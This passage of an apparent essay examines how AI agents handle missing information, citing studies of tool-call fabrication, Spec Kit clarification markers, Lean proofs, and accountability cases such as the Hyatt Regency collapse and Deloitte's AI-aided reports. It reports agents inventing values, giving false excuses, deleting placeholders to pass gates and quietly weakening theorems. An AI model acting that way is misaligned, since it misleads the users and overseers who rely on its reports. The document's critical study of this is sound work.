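Harder requests explain part of this pattern, since mistakes cluster around them. To measure the effect of the broken code separately, Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the original developers' correct code to build on for the requests that followed a mistake. The agents then failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often, so the broken code itself causes a considerable number of the failures.

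By themselves, the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. When asked to judge whether finished code was correct, models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Telling agents once that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the work raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed more mistakes when the message named the failing test. Once an agent had fixed a mistake, the next request went about as well as if the mistake had never happened.

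That last result is the best argument here for recording dependencies. If the warehouse owner reports a load of 250 psf, the agent can see from a register that the beams and footings were designed for 125 psf, which is more useful than a message that something is wrong with the platform. Nobody has tested whether agents make better repairs with such a register. It would also have missed many of the coding mistakes, because the agents thought their work was correct and had no guess to record. Each conversation started afresh, so any register would have had to be stored with the project's files to be available in the next one.

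The links can be incomplete. In Solver Agent, the main solver has to cite every assumption a step uses, and it may omit one. AgenticTO uses a cruder method that doesn't depend on the agent's memory. It stores a digital fingerprint of the specification with every tool call and marks earlier results as out of date if the specification changes. On the mezzanine, a change to the specified load would flag every beam size calculated for 125 psf, even if the agent had never recorded that figure as an assumption. But any other change to the specification, such as a new guardrail colour, would also flag the beam sizes, even though it doesn't affect them.

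## Placeholders and empty fields in agent output

An agent that has no value for the floor load can also leave it blank. Anyone can write "TBD" on a paper drawing, but agents pass much of their work to other software through forms, and many forms have no way to show that a value is missing.

### A field that has to hold a number

The developer of the mezzanine agent's beam-sizing tool might list its inputs in a schema, a machine-readable description of each field and the kind of value it accepts:

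```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "span_ft":       { "type": "number" },
    "dead_load_psf": { "type": "number" },
    "live_load_psf": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["span_ft", "dead_load_psf", "live_load_psf"]
}
```

The agent has the span (20 feet) and the dead load (5 psf) but no live load. The tool would reject both "TBD" and a call that omits the field, so the agent has to invent a number or stop and ask. Some harnesses enforce the schema as the model writes by blocking any token that would break it. If such a harness also forces the model to call the tool, the model can only write a number in that field.

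The developer can add a way out by replacing the last field with one that accepts either a load or a reason for not having one:

```json
"live_load": {
  "type": "object",
  "oneOf": [
    { "properties": { "psf": { "type": "number" } },
      "required": ["psf"], "additionalProperties": false },
    { "properties": { "missing_because": {
        "enum": ["not in brief", "asked, no reply yet", "not applicable"] } },
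      "required": ["missing_because"], "additionalProperties": false }
  ]
}
```

The agent must still fill in the field, so it can't simply overlook the load, but "not in brief" is now a valid entry. There are also simpler designs, which give the reader less information:

| Field design | What an agent without a load can enter | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Required number | An invented number | Nothing |
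| Optional number | Nothing at all | There is no load, perhaps because the agent forgot it |
| Required, number or null | Null, the standard code for "no value" | The agent had no load to enter |
| Required, number or reason | "Not in brief" | There is no load, and somebody should ask the owner |

The extra option also makes work for the developer, who has to decide what the tool does when no load is given. It should probably say that it can't size the beams and return any results that don't depend on the load.

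### Codes for absent values

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for a long time, because an empty box for a blood test could mean that nobody did the test, that the patient refused it or that the machine broke. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, therefore has a list of codes for why a value is absent. Several of them would suit the mezzanine:

| FHIR code | Meaning | Mezzanine example | Next step |
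|---|---|---|---|
| not-asked | Nobody tried to get the value | The brief gives no load | Ask the owner |
| temp-unknown | The value may become known later | RFI 7 is waiting for a reply | Work on the stairs |
| asked-unknown | The person asked doesn't know | The owner hasn't chosen the goods | Design for heavy storage, or wait |
| masked | Somebody is withholding the value for privacy or security | The goods are confidential | Ask for the load without the goods |
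| not-applicable | No proper value exists | Wind load on an indoor platform | None |
| error | A system failed | The load database is down | Try again |

A plain null would look the same in all six cases, although they call for different actions. In FHIR, a measurement can have a value or a reason for its absence, but not both. This rule prevents contradictions, but it also keeps the reason field from marking 125 psf as an estimate, so an agent that works from a provisional number needs a separate source tag.

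An agent could also give a false reason, such as entering "asked-unknown" without having asked anyone, and the owner would never hear the question. The code is more trustworthy if the form also requires evidence, such as the RFI number.

### Invented arguments in tool calls

In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) measured how often agents invent a required value. They collected 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research and wrote 174 requests that each omitted something the tool needed. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to train an image classifier without saying which folder contains the images.

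They gave these requests to nine language models that can run on a single workstation, with and without a reasoning step before the call. In the worst case, the model invented the missing value in 62.1% of the requests. The setting that was most accurate on ordinary requests did so in 27.6%. Across the nine models, the average was about 13% with reasoning and 38% without it. Models usually invented less with reasoning, though one of the nine invented more.

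Two settings with reasoning invented nothing, partly because they made fewer calls. They also failed to call any tool for 24.3% and 36.5% of the complete requests.

Tzanis and Klontzas also report that the language models handled at most 5.7% of the incomplete requests correctly. That figure is misleadingly low, because a response counted as correct only if it called the right tool and left the missing field empty. A response such as "Which folder?" failed because it included no tool call, although most users would be happy with it.

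The study's own design works more like the second schema above. Ordinary code turns each field into a multiple-choice question, with options taken from the request and the tool's description, plus "not specified". A small decision model picks an option and never writes text. If a required value is missing, the agent shows the user the field's name and description and waits.

Six agents of this kind handled 86.2% to 93.7% of the incomplete requests correctly. They never invented a value, since they could only choose from the options, but in two to six cases each, they filled the gap with a value from elsewhere in the request, which is like entering the mezzanine's 20-foot span as its floor load. The design didn't reduce accuracy on the other requests, where the best of the six got 93.9% fully right, compared with 91.3% for the best language model. But this method suits values that a user states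 or a schema lists, and wouldn't work for a field such as the body of an email.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "not specified" option, because the two kinds of agent differ in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would test the same language model with both versions of the schema. The strongest public models might do better than the ones in this study, which had to fit on one graphics card.

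### Tools that return nothing usable

An input can also go missing partway through a task, when a tool fails to return the value the agent needs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,024 requests for facts such as an account balance or a flight's status. To answer each one, the agent had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable.

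Suppose a tool returns "#Zx!!" as an account balance. An honest agent reports that the balance was unreadable. An agent that says the balance is $4,182.30, or passes on "#Zx!!" as the answer, is fabricating. Sethi and colleagues also count a false excuse as dishonest, such as "I am not able to access account balances" from an agent that has a tool for checking them.

Dishonest replies made up 10.17% of the total when the agent's standing instructions were neutral, 14.10% when they included an instruction to base its answer on the tool's result, and 24.67% with the instructions that come with CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The CrewAI figure comes from a simpler test procedure, so it isn't strictly comparable. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

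The form of the failure mattered far more than the instructions. These are the rates behind the 14.10%:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout message | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
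| "OK", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The last row probably looks worse than it is, because a reply like "Your balance is [REDACTED]" counts as fabrication but would fool very few customers. Sethi and colleagues don't report how many replies were like this and how many contained an invented balance. However, only one of 5,111 replies gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

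The most effective remedy in the study was a short instruction to start every answer with a line reading either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the agent to check the tool's result, without giving it a label for failure, reduced them only to 6.54%. This is good evidence for giving agents an explicit way to report a gap. Software can also read the line and hold back any answer marked FAILED.

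However, every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show how often the instruction makes an agent reject good data. It also tested the remedy on only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well over a year old.

### Partial data

An error message doesn't always stop an agent from giving an unfounded answer in a longer task. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool call fail in each run. Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15.3% of runs where they were denied access to a file, and in 14.7% of runs with a timeout. The tasks had several steps and other routes to the answer, so the agents had more opportunities to go wrong than in a single lookup.

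Partial data was worse, with fabrication in 38.3% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the true figure was $48,750. The tool had returned only half the rows, with no error message, and the agent had added those rows correctly. The missing rows were hard to notice because the rest still looked like a complete table. Cut-off text did so little harm in Sethi and colleagues' test because the cut removed the only value the agent needed, which made the gap obvious.

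Instructing agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. But with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%, because agents that treated the rows they had as complete found nothing to report. Kaynar and colleagues also tried a second model as a monitor, backed by code that checked whether the answer's main figures appeared in the tool results or followed from them. Overall fabrication fell to 10.8%, but with partial data it only fell to 32.1%. The $32,000 would pass such a check, since it follows from the rows the agent received.

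Fixing the tool would therefore be better than fixing the agent. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning hidden failures into explicit errors before they reach the model. A few lines of code can do this for nulls and "[REDACTED]". Detecting missing rows requires the expected row count, so a database tool should return something like "16 of 32 rows" with its data.

### Spec Kit's clarification markers

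Coding agents also write longer documents, which don't have a separate field for each piece of information that might be missing. Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from the software company GitHub, gives agents a marker for such gaps. The agent turns the user's description of a feature into a specification, then a plan, a list of tasks and finally code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), which announced the toolkit, says work shouldn't move to the next phase until the current one has passed its checks.

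The early template for specifications survives in notex.nvim's *Feature Specification*, a copy in another software project. It tells the agent not to guess. Wherever the agent would have to assume something, it must write a marker with a specific question, as in this sample requirement:

> System MUST retain user data for [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: retention period not specified]

A checklist at the end has a box for "No [NEEDS CLARIFICATION] markers remain". The checklist is labelled a gate, but the agent is instructed only to issue a warning if it finds a marker, whereas it must report an error if it finds technical details that belong in the plan. The gate consists of written instructions to the agent, so the same model writes the specification, looks for gaps and ticks the boxes.

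Later versions changed the rule. According to the Spec Kit documentation on Mintlify, a hosting service, the agent may leave at most three markers:

| | Early template | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear details | Mark every one | Guess most of them and mark up to three |
| What deserves a marker | Any assumption | Choices that strongly affect scope, security or users' experience |
| How long to keep user data | A sample marker | A sample guess: "Industry-standard practices" |
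| If markers remain | Warn the user | Ask multiple-choice questions, wait, and put the answers in the specification |

The cap saves the user time, and the agent is supposed to list its guesses in an assumptions section. But the cap stays the same however many serious gaps a feature has, so if there are four, the agent has to guess one of them.

How long a company may keep personal data depends on the law, the kind of data and what the company has promised its customers, so there's often no industry standard to follow. An agent that writes "two years" as the retention period has made a legal decision for the company. The documentation's sample specification for a login system has similar details, such as locking an account for 15 minutes after five failed attempts. That line doesn't show whether the user asked for those numbers.

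A separate command, clarify, can catch some of what the cap leaves out. According to Mintlify, the agent checks a list of categories for gaps, ranks the gaps by impact times uncertainty, and asks up to five questions, one at a time. This ranking is close to ranking by the expected loss from a wrong guess. The agent recommends an answer to each question, which the user can accept by typing "yes". The specification then records the question, the answer and the date, but the sample entries don't show whether the user chose the answer or accepted the agent's suggestion.

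The user can end clarify's questions early or skip the command. *Spec Kit*, GitHub's introduction to version 1.0.0, lists clarify as optional, and GitHub's *Reference* recommends it for features with "meaningful ambiguity". Another optional command, analyze, compares the finished documents. In a copy that Reimes published, it may only report problems, not change files.

No published study seems to have measured whether Spec Kit's markers reduce wrong guesses. A simple test would delete one important detail from each of a set of complete feature descriptions, then count the wrong guesses in the final code when agents are allowed no markers, three markers or unlimited markers. The best evidence so far is indirect. The results for the status line in Sethi and colleagues' study suggest that agents report gaps more often when they have a set wording for them, but a status line covers only one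 value, while a specification may have dozens.

### Unfinished proofs in Lean

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has a stricter kind of placeholder. A user who hasn't yet proved a step can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then lets other proofs use that step as if it were proved, but warns that the step uses `sorry`.

```lean
theorem step (a b : Nat) : a * b = b * a := by
  sorry

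theorem result : 125 * 20 = 20 * 125 := step 125 20

#print axioms result
-- 'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Here `step` states that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but its proof is missing. The second theorem, `result`, uses `step` but contains no `sorry` itself, so Lean gives no warning about it. The last command lists every unproved assumption that `result` depends on, and `sorryAx` in that list means that `result` depends on an unfinished proof. The check works even if the unfinished proof is a hundred theorems away.

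Lean computes this list from the proof itself, so nobody has to maintain it, unlike the list of dependents in an assumption register. Any proof that uses `step` also depends on the `sorry` in it, whereas someone can copy a floor load without the "(TBR-01)" that follows it.

Lean can do this because every use of an earlier result is explicit, which isn't true of a consultant's report. Calculations are more like Lean in this respect. In a spreadsheet, a cell containing #N/A makes every total that uses it show #N/A as well. A beam-sizing tool could be less strict and still calculate sizes from a live load marked "unconfirmed", putting the same mark on every size it returns.

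Lean's check shows whether a proof is complete, but not whether the theorem means what the user wanted. An agent that can't prove a difficult theorem could change it to an easier one without saying so, then prove that without any `sorry`. A developer can prevent this by fixing the theorem statement in advance and letting the agent edit only the proof.

### Markers that leak, vanish or never appear

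Sometimes a marker reaches the client. A letter that begins "Dear [Client name]" is embarrassing, but the client can see what's wrong. An invented fee of $4,000 in the same letter looks normal and could do much more damage. Leaked markers are fairly easy to prevent if they all have the same form. Spec Kit's documentation on Mintlify suggests searching the finished files for "[PLACEHOLDER]", but that wouldn't find a "[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: …]" marker, so the search has to cover every form the agent may write.

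Placeholders left in the output are more dangerous when it goes to a program instead of a person. Many programs treat an empty value as zero, so a blank live load can lead to a floor that can carry only its own weight. Anyone who adds an "unknown" option to a form therefore has to check that every program that later uses the data either handles that option or stops.

Agents can also delete markers to pass a gate, as engineers sometimes do with a TBR. Replacing "[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: retention period not specified]" with "two years" satisfies the check even if nobody has specified the period. Spec Kit allows only three markers and requires the agent to replace any others with guesses. Spreadsheet users similarly hide missing values when they wrap a formula in IFERROR so that it returns 0 instead of #N/A.

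A program can catch most deleted markers by comparing two versions of a document. For each missing marker, it looks for a recorded answer from the user or a new entry in the list of assumptions, and blocks the document if it finds neither. This check should run outside the agent, because an agent that checks its own work can wrongly report that every deletion was justified.

Comparing versions cannot reveal an invented value that never had a marker. The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue left no marker to search for or delete. Requiring a value or a reason in every field helps when an agent would otherwise skip a gap, but this agent would have confidently entered $32,000. The best protection in such cases is a tool that reports what it left out.

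## Who answers for a filled gap

A note such as "125 psf (assumed, owner to confirm)" marks the figure as a guess, but it doesn't make anyone accountable for it. Accountability requires a named person who has the authority to accept the guess, accepts it, and will face some consequence if it is wrong.

A drawing can have either property without the other:

| On the mezzanine drawing | Can a reader see the assumption? | Does anyone answer for it? |
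|---|---|---|
| "125 psf", entered by an agent, no signature | No | No |
| "125 psf (assumed)", no name | Yes | No |
| "125 psf", under an engineer's seal | No | Yes, the engineer |
| "125 psf (assumed, accepted by the warehouse owner)", under an engineer's seal | Yes | Yes, the owner for the load and the engineer for the beams |

A consultant can disclose an assumption in fine print and still leave the client to check it. *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026) describes a dispute over a staffing review that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Wellington's city council. Deloitte warned in the fine print that the assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. The mayor complained that AI had written large chunks of the report, which counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million. Deloitte had not offered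 a refund. Under that wording, the council still had to validate the assumptions itself after paying $435,000.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways collapsed into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City during a crowded dance, killing 114 people. The walkways had hung one above the other, and the hotel had been open for about a year. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, describes in detail who had assumed what.

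The structural engineering firm, G.C.E., had designed the walkways to hang from the roof on six long steel rods. Each rod passed through a hollow beam under the fourth-floor walkway down to a beam under the second-floor one, and a nut beneath each beam held it up. Havens Steel, which made the steelwork, asked to replace each long rod with two shorter ones. This avoided threading the entire rod, according to The Engineer's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* (2006).

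In the new arrangement, the upper rods held up the fourth-floor beams, and the lower rods hung the second-floor walkway from those beams. The fourth-floor connections therefore had to support both walkways instead of one, and the design load on each connection rose from 20,300 pounds to 40,700.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) found that even with the original rods, the connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. That would still have held the people who were there that evening. With the shorter rods, the walkways could support little more than their own weight.

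Neither company had properly designed the connection. By custom, a structural engineer can leave the design of some connections to the fabricator, and shows this in how the drawing presents them. Daniel Duncan, G.C.E.'s project engineer, testified that he had meant Havens to design these connections. But his drawings looked like a finished design and left out important loads that Havens would have needed. Some of the load information was on his preliminary sketches but not on the final drawings.

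Havens assumed the connections had already been designed and prepared its shop drawings, the detailed drawings for making the steel, on that basis. Either company could have designed the connection, but because the drawings were ambiguous, neither did (Rechtien, 2014, *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*). This was also an unstated guess, though about who had done the work rather than about a number.

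Several people came close to finding it. A G.C.E. technician who was checking the shop drawings asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two. Duncan answered that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". One of the architects asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was, without having done the necessary calculations. (The engineers maintained that the architect had asked only about its appearance.)

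G.C.E.'s procedures required a detailed check of connections like these, but the firm returned 42 shop drawings, stamped as reviewed, ten days after receiving them. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings that showed the rod change.

The last chance came in October 1979, when part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium, and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported, "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory", but it had checked only the roof steel. Anyone who later searched the project's files would have found the responsible firm's written assurance that the walkways were safe.

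### What a seal commits an engineer to

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in 1984. After a 27-day hearing, an administrative commission found gross negligence, and the board revoked Duncan's and Gillum's licences and G.C.E.'s certificate to practise. The court upheld all three revocations in 1988 but reversed one misconduct finding against Gillum, over the atrium check, because the board hadn't included that charge in its complaint.

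Gillum hadn't designed the connection, but his seal was on the structural drawings. A seal is an engineer's personal stamp, and in Missouri it had the legal force of a signature. Under the state's law at the time, an engineer who sealed any plan became responsible for the whole engineering project, including documents that other people prepared later. An engineer could avoid this only by attaching a sealed statement that listed the documents he was vouching for and disclaimed the rest, and Gillum hadn't attached one.

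He argued that he couldn't answer for shop drawings by Havens's employees, because he had no authority over them, and that engineers customarily relied on fabricators for such work. The court replied that a custom can't override a statute. The law existed so that the public could hold one identified engineer responsible, and that engineer couldn't pass that responsibility to anyone else.

The court also treated Duncan's assurance to the architect as grounds for discipline in itself, because he had said the change was safe without knowing whether it was. The engineers had breached their duty by approving the design, whether or not the walkways fell. Professional discipline can therefore punish a silent guess that does no harm, which an ordinary claim for damages usually can't.

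The penalty had limits, however. The Engineer reported in 2006 that both men were practising in other states.

How much supervision a seal requires is open to dispute. In *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, a developer fell out with its architect over a fee and hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to complete the plans. Bird hadn't supervised the architect's work, but he reviewed the plans, made the changes the planning commission required, and sealed every page. The board sought to discipline him in 2003, although nobody claimed the final plans were substandard. An engineer who seals an AI agent's draft is in a similar position, and judging by the board's argument, a careful review at the end may not satisfy a regulator.

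Some clients now have rules to prevent the confusion over responsibility for connection design that occurred at the Hyatt. The University of Missouri's *Consultant Procedures & Design Guidelines* (2025) requires specifications to state clearly who designs the steel connections, and requires that party to seal the designs.

### What a signature commits a lawyer to

When an American lawyer signs a document for a federal court, the signature covers that document, a narrower promise than Gillum's seal, which covered a whole project. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Factual claims need evidence, but a lawyer may include one that will probably have evidence later if the document specifically identifies it as such, much like an engineer's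 TBR.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known American case of sanctions for citations invented by AI, the lawyer who signed the document had relied on a colleague's research. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, had used ChatGPT to find cases for a passenger who was suing an airline. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca didn't check the cases, and several of them didn't exist.

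The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the court ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies. They filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He did not object to lawyers using AI for research, as long as they made sure their filings were accurate.

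Like Gillum, LoDuca had put his name to work he hadn't checked. But LoDuca's opponent had a reason to look up every case in the filing, and did so within weeks. Nobody had a similar reason to recalculate the walkway's connections.

### Deloitte's invented sources

A consultant's report often has no such opponent. In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The report appeared in July 2025, and the academic Christopher Rudge noticed that some of its sources seemed not to exist. A newspaper article about the suspected use of AI appeared on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, according to correspondence published by the Department of Finance.

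Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, describe three academic references that didn't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version of the report leaves out more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include a reporter's enquiry about the suspect works. One entry gives an author, title, publisher, year and page numbers (47–9), details that make a reference look as though someone consulted the book.

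According to BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*, the corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to help prepare it, which the original hadn't mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its A$439,000 fee. In October Deloitte (2025) also sent the department a letter of apology on behalf of the whole firm. According to its letterhead, a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability.

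So the firm answered for the errors, but only after an outsider had found them. Whether anyone can demand an answer varies by place. In October 2026, Western Australia was seeking its own refund from Deloitte over fake references and wrong sums in a report on universities (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). In Canada, a watchdog said it had no power to investigate the firm's use of AI in a $1.6 million government report (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

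The errors in these cases call for different records:

| Error | A record that would probably have exposed it | A record that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company designed the Hyatt connection | A note on the drawing naming the designer, with the loads | Three review stamps |
| The rod change doubled the load | A load calculation for the new arrangement, filed with the approval | A log entry with Duncan's reply |
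| The cases in *Mata* didn't exist | A copy of each case from a legal database | LoDuca's signature, or ChatGPT's copies |
| Deloitte's sources didn't exist | A saved page from each source, with the name of the person who opened it | An assumption register, or a statement that AI had helped |

An assumption register wouldn't have helped Deloitte much, because people don't usually think of a reference as an assumption. A disclosure of AI use might have made readers more suspicious, but it wouldn't have shown them which footnote to check. The useful records all contain something a person or program can check against something outside the document.

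### Do approvers really review?

Many agents show their work to a user who approves it, which seems to make the user accountable for every gap the agent filled. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows the user a log of its steps.

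In the first study, 12 people used the agent for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price, and only two people noticed.

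The researchers then designed a display that made such choices explicit and tested it with 12 new participants. Each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they saw the ordinary log with screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a list of the agent's assumptions and a list of the task's requirements, with each requirement marked by a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking an item took them to the relevant part of the log. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

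| Average result | Ordinary log | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is only two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right ones. With the new display, people who caught an error did so faster, but those who missed one were more confident.

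With the ordinary log, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (3.6) than of the right ones (5.0). With the new display, they were about equally sure of both (4.8 and 4.7). An approver's doubts can prompt a second look, and the new display seems to have removed that signal.

The participants liked seeing the assumptions. One said that finding them in the ordinary log took a lot of reading, whereas the new display showed clearly that the agent had chosen the most common breed of dog when others were possible. Some wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, and three disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions. Two worried that a short list meant something was missing. Another felt that the results were correct because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, but an agent can make a sensible assumption and then misread a web page.

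These results are only suggestive. The sample was small, all the participants worked for a large technology company, and the ranges of uncertainty are wide. The display combined assumptions with ticks, links and highlighting, so the green ticks may have caused the extra confidence. The researchers made the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Each task also had one right answer, and several participants thought the assumptions would be more useful in everyday work.

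The participants were also only imagining that the tasks were their own, and no one would lose money or a licence over a wrong approval. Real approvers might try harder, but they would rarely have five minutes for each answer. Participants caught 54% of the wrong answers, close to the 60% chance of catching a wrong guess in the earlier cost example. An approver who clicks through a list in ten seconds would surely catch fewer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

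### An agent has nothing to lose

A sceptic could object that professional conventions can't carry over to agents. Engineers mark their guesses partly because they could lose their licence for hiding one. An agent has no licence, fee or career to lose, so a register it fills in looks like a professional record but isn't backed by the threat that keeps professionals honest.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a proposal about the security of AI agents, supports part of this objection. If a colleague approves a change, others can question or punish them afterwards. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the people who built the surrounding system have assigned the responsibility. Agents also produce work faster than people can review it, outsiders can steer them by planting text in what they read, and they sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds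 for what they say.

But professions already depend on people who face no professional penalty. Missouri's law exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, and let unlicensed staff do engineering work if a licensed engineer supervised and checked it. At G.C.E. the technician asked the right question, and the failure lay in the answer from Duncan, who had a licence to lose. An agent can do the technician's job while the duties fall on the people around it:

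- The *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to work, decides which gaps it may fill and answers for the damage if that choice was careless.
- The *approver* accepts particular values and answers for those values.
- The person in charge of the *release gate* answers for what it lets through, since software can block a drawing but can't bear a penalty.

This reply shows who can be penalised, but not that penalties will make anyone check. Gillum risked losing his licence and still didn't look at the connections. Penalties can also fall on the wrong person. Dykstra uses "liability sink" for an approver who takes the blame but can't understand or challenge what the agent did. The Missouri court could fairly reject Gillum's plea that he had no authority, because his firm could have refused to approve the shop drawings, and he could have disclaimed them under seal. Someone who sees a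 summary and an "approve" button, with 200 more approvals waiting, has no comparable choice.

The deployer should therefore probably bear the largest share of the responsibility, because it decides what the approver sees and how long the approver has to review it. Approvers could also have something like Missouri's sealed disclaimer, which would let them accept the floor load, for example, without vouching for the beam calculations.

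Dykstra proposes attaching each critical assumption to the claim that it supports, along with the evidence and a responsible person or role. For the mezzanine, such a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The beams on S-201 can carry the floor's live load |
| Evidence | Beam calculation, repeated by a program that the agent can't edit |
| Assumption | The live load is 125 psf |
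| Who can accept the assumption | The warehouse owner, by name |
| Who answers for the claim | The project engineer, by name |
| Still unknown | What goods the owner will store |
| What would invalidate the claim | A reply naming heavier goods, or a new tenant |
| Allowed until then | Laying out the stairs, but not ordering steel |

The statuses in some agents' ledgers can already block an action, and this record also states who may lift the block. A separate program supplies the evidence, so the agent can't confirm its own claims, as ChatGPT did when it told Schwartz that the case was real. People also have to decide in advance which actions the agent may take, and the agent can't widen those limits while it works.

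The proposal includes two ways to test such a system. The first is to check whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. The second is to change something and time how long the system takes to detect it. An auditor could replace cushions with ceramic tiles in the mezzanine's brief and see how soon the beam sizes lose their approval. A similar test for approvers would involve planting an assumption known to be wrong and counting how many people accept it.

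Dykstra calls the proposal "a framework, not a completed method" and reports no trial of it. The proposal also leaves open who answers for the combined result when different people are each responsible for one part. Missouri settled that question for buildings by making the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the whole project.
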